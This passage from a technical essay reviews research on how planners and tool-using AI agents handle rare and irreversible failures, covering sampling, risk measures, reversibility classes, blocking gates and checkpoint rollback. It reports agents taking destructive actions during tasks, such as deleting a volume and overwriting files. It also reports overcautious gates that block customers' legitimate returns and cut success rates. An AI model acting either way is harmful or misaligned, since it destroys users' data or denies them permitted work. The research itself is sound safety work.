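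Extra computation doesn't explain CoLaP's advantage. With about 20 times as many candidate plans, the single-future planner took as long per decision as CoLaP, but its average success rate on four hazard tasks rose only from 59.6% to 61.8%, compared with 81.4% for CoLaP. This is strong evidence that single-future planning with a learned model can miss hazards in the way that determinization does, at least when the hazards are common.

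On all three manipulation tasks, a policy trained directly on the recordings, with no planning, did better than CoLaP. When the robot carries the cube, its arm fills most of the image and the cube's position barely changes the embedding, so the planner drops the cube and matches the arm's pose in the goal image. When the pusher has to steer a block round a pit, the safe route first takes it away from its position in the goal image, and a planner that looks five steps ahead rarely completes the route. The published planner pushes straight across and does better. Even with the hazards switched off, the single-future planner with time to goal solved only 19.5% of the block tasks and none of the cube tasks, so handling risk better could have improved those results only a little.

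### Outcomes too rare to sample

The hazards in CoLaP's tests aren't rare, since a typical crossing fails half the time. The lowest risk tested was 25% per crossing, and CoLaP was not retrained for it. At that risk, it succeeded on 99.5% of the ice tasks and 98.0% of those with the thin danger zone, compared with 92.0% and 86.5% for planning with only one future.

The network also had help in learning about the hazards. Moments just before a possible fall were rare in the recordings, so the developers raised their share to half of its training data. They selected these moments by the agent's logged position and not by whether it fell, which keeps the odds of a fall correct but required them to know where the danger was. Without that help, a rare outcome would have little influence on training. By the formula above, a network that never shows a fall scores only $p^2$ worse than a perfect one,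 which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and 0.0001 when $p$ is 1%.

On held-out recordings, the share of sampled futures that showed a fall matched the real rate of falls. However, the check grouped all nonzero shares into bins 25 percentage points wide, so it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 20% one.

Even a perfect sampler may not draw a rare outcome. The chance that $n$ independent futures all miss an outcome of probability $p$ is $(1-p)^n$:

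| Probability of the outcome | Chance that 8 futures miss it | Futures needed to see it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.4% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 43% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.2% | 2,995 |

CoLaP scores 300 candidate plans in each of 15 rounds, so imagining eight futures per plan means 36,000 futures per decision, not counting the alternative endings. With 2,995 futures per plan, the total would be about 13.5 million. The same formula applies to checking a world model against reality. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) uses it to calculate the chance that random test games miss a rare rule, and recommends testing on the situations that competent play reaches.

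CoLaP draws new random numbers in each round, so a fall with a 1% probability has about a 70% chance of appearing in at least one of the 15 rounds. This doesn't help much, because each round picks its best plans without using the futures from earlier rounds.

With these numbers, ignoring a 1% chance of falling would be correct. Crossing averages $0.99\times 10+0.01\times 50=10.4$ steps, far below the 20 for going round. Going round is better only if being stuck counts as more than 1,010 steps, which a time to goal capped at about 50 can't represent. If being stuck counted as 5,000 steps, crossing would average 59.9, but a sample of eight futures would usually include no fall and give an average of 10. A rare disaster therefore changes the choice of plan only if its penalty is large enough and the calculation includes it.

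Importance sampling can make a rare disaster appear in a small sample. The planner draws futures from an altered model in which the disaster is more likely, and weights each future by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a fall has a 1% chance in the original model and a 50% chance in the altered one, each sampled fall has a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$. A sample of eight futures then misses the fall only 0.4% of the time, and the estimated risk is still correct on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) use this method to estimate how often a language model produces rare harmful outputs. A planner would need to know how to alter its model to make the disaster more likely, and the method can't detect a disaster that has zero probability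 in the original model.

### Putting the odds into the cost

A planner can also allow for chance without sampling at all. Keyder and Geffner (2008), in *The HMDP Planner for Planning with Probabilities*, describe HMDPP, which keeps determinization but changes the costs. It starts from all-outcomes determinization, but assumes that if the chosen outcome doesn't happen, nothing changes and the agent can try again. For an action with cost $c$ and success probability $p$, leading to a state with remaining cost $V$, the total expected cost $Q$ satisfies

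$$Q=c+(1-p)Q+pV,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q=\frac{c}{p}+V.$$

This gives server B a cost of $1/0.30\approx 3.33$, which is the average number of attempts it takes. But it treats the destroyed table on server A as another harmless timeout, which gives A a cost of $1/0.70\approx 1.43$, so the planner chooses A. It also gets the climber problem wrong, giving climbing alone a cost of $1/0.6\approx 1.67$ and getting help a cost of 2.

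Keyder and Geffner acknowledge that this method ignores an action's undesired effects, so HMDPP doesn't rely on it alone. HMDPP also solves a simplified MDP that keeps the alternative outcomes and their probabilities, and ranks actions by the resulting estimate. It uses the first method's costs only to choose among the top-ranked actions. Its protection against dead ends therefore comes from solving the simplified MDP, and probably depends on whether that MDP still contains the danger.

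A small change makes the costs themselves handle a rare loss. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) gives each robot action a separate cost for recovering from failure. If a success costs $c$ and a failure costs $c'$ on average, the same algebra gives

$$Q=c+\frac{1-p}{p}\,c'+V.$$

Suppose the penalty for losing a table is equal to 1,000 attempts. One in 30 of server A's failures is a loss and the rest are timeouts with a penalty of 1, so the average penalty for its failures is 34.3. The formula then gives A a total penalty of about 15.7, close to the true 15.5, and B's is still 3.33. The planner chooses B even though it plans as if every transfer will succeed. A deterministic planner can therefore account for a 1% chance of loss without sampling, as long as someone supplies the probability and the penalty.

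Other planners from that period account for chance but could still miss a rare disaster. Pineda and Zilberstein describe FF-Hindsight, which samples several deterministic futures and solves each with FF, so it needs as many samples as any other sampler to include a rare outcome. RFF, which won the 2008 competition, adds contingency plans until the chance of reaching an unplanned state falls below a threshold. With a 5% threshold, the plan could omit a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening, however bad it was.

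### Risk measures

A more cautious planner could give extra weight to bad outcomes. One way is to score each plan by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result across its worst outcomes, such as the worst 25%. In a test of CoLaP with sampled futures but no branching, CVaR scoring averaged 58.1% over the nine tasks, compared with 60.0% for the ordinary average, so the extra caution didn't help.

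CVaR can weight only the outcomes that a planner has considered. If none of eight sampled futures contains a fall, the worst two (25%) won't contain one either. Even with exact probabilities, the worst 25% may include too many ordinary outcomes. In the ice example, the 1% chance of a fall makes up 1/25 of that group, so CVaR scores crossing at $10+40/25=11.6$ steps, and the planner still chooses to cross. Using only the worst 1% raises this to 50 steps, but estimating it takes far more than eight samples.

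Caution about one hazard can also make a planner worse at other tasks. In one experiment, the developers replaced the world model with the real simulator and scored futures by their summed squared distances to the goal. Switching from the average to CVaR reduced falls on the ice from 17.0% of episodes to 4.0%, but it also reduced success with the locked door from 87.5% to 55.0%. Scoring by expected time, without a risk measure, gave 100% success on the ice and 87.0% with the door. *Safe Start* (2026) describes the same tension between average performance and extreme risk, and calls optimising decisions to prevent rare catastrophes a largely open problem.

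A simple approach for agents that call tools is to multiply an action's chance of failure by how bad the failure would be. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks of 20 actions in which a program decides which actions to check, test in a sandbox or send to a person for approval. All the methods in the table had the same computing budget.

| How the program decides what to check | Tasks with a serious failure | Actions sent for approval |
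|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Consequence of failure | 4.38% | 13.8% |
| Chance times consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL, which also counts the cost of each check | 7.02% | 8.7% |

Ranking by the chance of failure alone did worst, because it used many checks on mistakes that hardly mattered. Ranking by consequence alone prevented the most serious failures, so it may be useful when nobody knows the probability. But Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works, for example that human approval removes 96% of failures. The results therefore only show which rule does best if such assumptions hold.

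### Asking what could go wrong

A language model can describe a one-in-a-thousand accident without first drawing 3,000 samples. The difficulty is getting the model to identify the right accident and weight it correctly.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, trained a model to list several possible responses to an action, each with a probability and an expected result. In their example, a buyer would accept a price of \$90 with probability 0.6 or \$80 with probability 0.9. The seller should ask for \$80 because it earns \$72 on average instead of \$54. In simulated negotiations, customers who used the list scored 273 on average, compared with 206 when the model predicted one response and 256 when the agent averaged 30 sampled futures. With the same kind of training as these alternatives, the list scored 261, so most of the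 gain over predicting one response came from considering more than one future.

The training data came from repeating each action 50 times. A response that occurs 1% of the time would be missing from 61% of these sets of 50. When it did occur, it would probably go into a leftover category that has a probability and an average value but no description. The agent's numerical score would still include the loss, but the agent couldn't read what had been lost.

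Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a model to warn an agent only when it predicts that the agent's next action will lead to trouble. On ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 54.6% of tasks on its own, 58.5% when given a prediction of the next observation, and 71.4% when given warnings. Reinforcement learning raised the last figure to 78.9%. The gains were smaller on a set of web tasks, where success rose from 72.7% to 80.4%.

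Wang and colleagues got their examples of trouble mainly by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. They ran each task three times, so they had a 3% chance of recording a failure that happens once in 100 runs. They also had to rebalance the data, because with the original proportions the model gave warnings on only 3.2% of steps in ScienceWorld and the agent did worse.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of listing failures. Before any action that changes something, the agent states what the action should achieve, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and investigates each one without changing anything. If it confirms one, it drafts a different action. For example, an agent that splits a dinner bill among the people on the invitation might suspect that someone cancelled,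 and check the messages.

The test ran Qwen3.5-27B, without extended reasoning, on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. The next table shows the percentage of the harder tasks that the agent completed, separating the effect of looking for errors from the effect of writing the list before investigating.

| What the agent looks for | Written list first | No written list |
|---|---|---|
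| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action needs | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking an agent how an action could be wrong helped only when the agent had to write down its concerns before checking them. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent that raises and checks concerns together tends to raise those it expects to resolve easily. This is good evidence that listing possible failures corrects wrong beliefs, which cause most damage according to the third view.

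It does much less to handle chance. If the agent can't confirm or dismiss a suspicion because the answer depends on what happens during execution, such as whether the network fails, it marks the suspicion "deferred" and goes ahead. An agent about to use server A could correctly write that the transfer might destroy the table, find no way to check, and send the table anyway. A better rule for deferred suspicions would have the agent estimate the probability and the loss, then compare the action with a safer one. Oh and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

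Naming a danger also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid it. *InvThink* (2025) trains models to list harms, consequences and precautions before answering a question, which is different from making a tool call. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), older models that could often recognise a risk passed only 4.8% to 25.6% of tests that required them to avoid it while carrying out a task. Claude 3.5 passed 18.3% with ordinary instructions and 55.2% with a safety prompt. Adding a separate program to check its actions for risks raised the pass rate to 79.6%.

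## Recognising, avoiding and undoing irreversible actions

A planner that has identified a dead end still needs a rule for how much effort to spend avoiding it. Kolobov and colleagues analyse two such rules, an infinite penalty for failure and a finite one, which can lead to different choices.

### Two ways to price a dead end

Suppose the disk that holds a customer table is failing. A program can copy the table now, which takes 1 step and has a 0.1% chance of losing it. Or it can repair the disk before copying, which takes 50 steps in all and lowers the chance to 0.05%.

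With an infinite penalty, the program repairs the disk first, because that gives the higher chance of success. With a penalty of 1,000 steps, the expected total is $1+0.001\times 1000=2$ steps for copying now and $50+0.0005\times 1000=50.5$ for repairing first, so the program copies the table now. Once the penalty exceeds $49/0.0005=98{,}000$ steps, the program repairs first, as it does with an infinite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues show that a high enough finite penalty always gives a policy that is also optimal under the infinite one.

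The infinite penalty can make a planner absurdly cautious, because it would justify 50 million extra steps to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. But when a completely safe plan exists, the planner can find it by knowing only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. Researchers still use this rule, and *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the cost of failed attempts, up to the moment when the goal becomes unreachable.

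A finite penalty $D$ has a less obvious problem. Suppose a state's only action costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$, reaches the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is

$$\varepsilon(D+1)+(1-\varepsilon)D=D+\varepsilon,$$

so the state looks worse than a dead end even though the goal is still reachable. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay $D$ and give up whenever going on would cost at least that much.

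Software agents can usually give up too, by handing the task back, but this model gives stopping the same penalty, $D$, as destroying the table. Suppose $D$ is 1,000 and the only action left takes 1 step, succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise destroys the table. The expected penalty for trying it, including the step, is 991. This is less than the 1,000 for stopping, so the agent tries it, although stopping would have kept the table safe. A designer can prevent this by giving the loss of the table its own, larger penalty.

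### When a deadline favours the risky action

Server B was the right choice in the earlier example because the program could keep retrying until a transfer succeeded. Berman, Brafman and Karpas point out in *Online Planning in MDPs with Stochastic Durative Actions* (2025) that a deadline can reverse this kind of choice. If there isn't enough time to retry the safe action, a risky action with a high chance of success may be better.

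For server A (70% success, 1% loss) and server B (30% success, no loss), the table shows the chance of finishing before the deadline.

| Attempts left | Always A | Always B | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 83.2% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |

The best plan uses server B while at least five attempts remain and switches to server A for the last four, even though neither server has changed.

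This calculation treats a late table and a destroyed one as equally bad. If losing the table is instead $L$ times as bad as missing the deadline, the expected penalty on the last attempt is $0.29+0.01L$ for A and 0.70 for B, so A is better only if $L$ is below 41. Above that, the program should never use A. I expect $L$ to be far above 41 for most databases.

Berman and colleagues' planner maximises the chance of reaching the goal before the deadline. It learns about outcomes by sampling actions, so it could still miss a rare dead end.

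### Learning which changes are reversible

Penalties only help if the planner knows which outcomes to penalise. Reinforcement-learning researchers have tried to avoid needing labelled failures by having agents learn which actions they can undo.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return to the starting conditions. If the reset policy gets a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, its value for an action, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, estimates the probability that it can still return to those conditions after that action. Before the forward policy acts, the program checks this value. If the value is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy.

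In a small grid with traps, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the time to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward, although it learned somewhat more slowly.

Another grid had two goals with equal rewards, but the agent could never leave one of them. The reset policy kept the agent away from that goal. Reaching it would have counted as success in the task, so the method can penalise irreversible changes that the task's goal doesn't cover. For example, it could protect the invoice archive from being overwritten if the reset policy also had to restore the archive.

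A threshold can miss rare losses. If an action has a 1% chance of an irreversible loss, a perfect reset policy still succeeds 99% of the time, so a threshold of 0.4 lets the action through. A threshold above 0.99 would block it, but would also block many harmless actions unless the reset policy was almost perfect. Eysenbach and colleagues add that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

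Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility from the order of events. They trained a classifier to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same recording came first. If it predicts the order with high confidence, the change between the two is probably irreversible. For example, a broken vase comes after an intact one in every recording, while an open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it.

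They proved that this is a sound warning sign. Let $\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ returns to $s$ after action $a$, and let $\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the average probability, over the next states $s'$, that $s$ comes after $s'$ in a recording. Then

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)\ge\tfrac12\,\phi_\pi(s,a),$$

so a very low score means that the agent seldom gets back. It may just mean that the agent never tries. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the garden, the classifier may learn that this order is fixed, so the method needs agents whose behaviour varies.

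Grinsztajn and colleagues used the score in two ways, which resemble the two methods of handling dead ends. One adds a penalty for irreversible changes, which a large enough reward can outweigh. The other rejects any action whose score is too low. In a simulated garden where walking on grass spoils it, an agent with the rejection rule learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass, though it learned more slowly. The classifier had trained on recordings of an agent that moved at random and presumably often spoiled the grass.

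This method also works less well when irreversible outcomes are rare. A fully reversible action scores about 0.5 if the agent goes back and forth freely. A 1% chance of an irreversible loss lowers the score only to about 0.495, a difference that no practical classifier could reliably detect.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when the agent is already in an irreversible state. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for judging reversibility over a fixed window of time and for using one threshold everywhere. It replaces that method's classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state within a set number of steps, and adds an explicit rollback. CoLaP's time to the goal is related to these methods, since it also learns from recordings which changes happen in only one direction.

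### Reversibility classes for tools

Agents that call tools often don't need to learn reversibility by trial and error, because someone can write down what each tool does. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
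| R2 | A further action compensates at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

R1 requires that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that the agent already has permission to write it back, and that nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A database log might meet the first requirement but not the others.

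The class can depend on a tool's arguments as well as its name. Each tool starts in the class that fits its broadest effect, and rules can lower the class for narrower calls. An unrecognised call goes into R4. The program that enforces the classes prompts a person before any R2, R3 or R4 call and leaves other calls to the user's existing settings.

This check doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs or on any probability. In the PocketOS incident, a rule classifying deletion through Railway's API as R3 or R4 would have required approval regardless of what the agent had guessed about the volume. Deletion through the dashboard, which Railway could reverse, might belong in a lower class.

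A rare outcome also counts as much as a common one once it is in the description. If the record for server A includes the possible destruction of the table, the transfer belongs in R4 whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million. But by default the class describes a call that succeeds as requested, and Waghmare and Sufi leave malfunctions out of their model. The classification itself therefore rests on a nominal outcome, in which a transfer to A is no more dangerous than one to B. The check misses the rare loss in the original example unless somebody adds the accident to the record.

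Everything then depends on whether the descriptions are right. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Their program returned the expected class in all 738 rule checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this tests only the code. Other comparisons suggest that the labels are much less certain:

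- Tools' own built-in hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive", implied a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that they could compare.
- Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the registry. Another 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo, and 6 in one that is easier.

The reviewer's ratings aren't necessarily better. In one case, an AI suggested rating a browser search tool as R0 because it overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. Whoever writes the rule could make a similar mistake and allow the Prisma command from the shadow-database incident, because comparing two database structures sounds harmless unless they know what the agent didn't.

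Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where the gate would have stepped in. In 29 attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the gate asked for approval every time, while a simple rule of asking before every write caught 18. The gate caught the other 11 because it treats web pages as a possible way to leak data. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the gate asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, so the classes didn't reduce interruptions. The harmful actions in the replay came from attacks rather than accidents.

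### Blocking calls that have no inverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go a step further by looking for the actions that would undo a call before the agent makes it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, and gives each entry a confidence weight $w$ between 0 and 1. POLAR then scores the call:

| What the entry records | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the effect exactly | $w$ |
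| The effect is reversible while some condition holds | $w$ if it holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly compensates, with a loss $\ell$ | $w(1-\ell)$ |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The call has an outside effect, such as an email | 0 |

If undoing the agent's proposed actions takes several steps, POLAR uses the lowest score among them. It blocks anything that scores below 0.80. For example, a change with a weight of 0.95 and a 10% loss scores 0.855 and goes ahead, while the same change with a 20% loss scores 0.76 and is blocked. The weight measures confidence in the entry, not the probability of an accident.

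Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service, with 150 attempts per model in each of three domains. These are the average scores out of 1 in two of them:

| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Retail, no gate | Retail, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | 0.387 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
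| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | 0.478 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

POLAR improved the results of four of the six models on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18, and worsened those of the two strongest. Across all three domains, it improved only 8 of the 18 results. Some runs ended in errors. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs, the four airline gains shrank slightly overall, and the confidence interval for Gemini Flash-Lite's gain included zero.

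The search for an inverse may not explain even these gains. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues kept only the entries for exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak models may do better when something stops them from changing bookings, because many of their changes are wrong.

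In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations. Customers often want these actions, so an irreversible effect is a poor reason to refuse them outright. Asking the customer to confirm would make more sense, but Kang and colleagues have no reliable results for a version that does this. They also didn't label which blocked calls were harmful, so the scores don't measure how much damage POLAR prevented. If an entry wrongly lists an inverse and omits an irreversible effect, POLAR can approve the call.

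### Checkpoints and undo

A backup makes some irreversible outcomes reversible, so the planner no longer has to foresee them. Suppose the program copies its table before using server A, and copying and restoring the table each take as long as one transfer. Moving the table then takes as long as $1+1.01/0.70\approx 2.44$ transfers on average, compared with 3.33 for server B. A is now the better choice, so even a planner that ignores the 1% chance of an accident chooses correctly.

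*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that work on files. The software saves the agent's context and workspace before each decision. When the agent concludes it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and context to that point and adds the note.

They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks in which many ordinary operations destroy information. After each submission, a checking program described the first requirement that the work failed to meet. These are the success rates:

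| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on, with a safety review of every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task where rewinding helped, the agent had to catalogue image files, including six deliberately broken ones that it was supposed to preserve. It ran the cataloguing tool in the wrong mode, and the tool overwrote the broken files with valid ones. An agent that carried on without rewinding made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs and used the right mode. The wrong mode was certain to overwrite the files, so better sampling of chance outcomes wouldn't have prevented the loss.

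Restoring only part of an agent's state can do harm. When Zhuang and colleagues restored GPT-5.4's context but not its files, its success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when it simply carried on. The restored context described files that had since changed, which probably gave the agent false beliefs about its workspace. *ChronoMem* (2026) could create a similar mismatch, because it restores only an agent's long-term memory and leaves other systems to the application.

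AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the agent pays a supplier and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, the money is still gone, but the restored context has no record of the payment. The agent may pay again unless the note mentions the first payment. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to prevent such repeats.

The agent also needs a signal that it should roll back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives its agent a similar tool and tells it to roll back when, for example, its actions repeat without progress. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the signal came from the checking program. If the agent had overwritten an invoice archive that no requirement mentioned, nothing would have prompted it to roll back.

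Undoing an action can itself destroy work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after a colleague had edited it, the restoration erased the colleague's changes in every test. Merging the versions kept those changes if they were in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve if the edits overlapped. Recovery can also depend on details that a general label would miss. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a rich editor.

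### The cost of caution

Checking every action can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. In Zhuang and colleagues' test, a small model reviewed each proposed action and blocked any it considered unsafe, as well as any for which its own answer was unreadable. GPT-5.4's success rate fell by nearly half, although GPT-5.4 mini's hardly changed. A better reviewer might have reduced success much less, so this is evidence against poor checks more than against checks in general.

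Asking a person also takes up that person's time. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the gate made about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. The replay can't show whether people would have read the requests carefully.

A check that ignores probability can't separate the worthwhile interruptions from the rest of these. If asking is as bad as losing 30 steps and a loss is as bad as losing 1,000, asking is worthwhile only when the risk is above 3%. An agent that goes only by an action's reversibility class will ask at a risk of 0.003% just as it would at 30%. It would be more efficient to use the class to choose which actions to examine, and estimate the risk only for those. When nobody can estimate the risk, asking every time is probably still right for large losses.

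Backups can replace some of the questions. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a confirmed backup can move a private file edit into R1, so the agent no longer has to ask. If the backup fails, the edit returns to its original class. In their replay, backups removed only one of the 1,904 requests on ordinary runs, although they should help a lot in programming, where most changes are to files.
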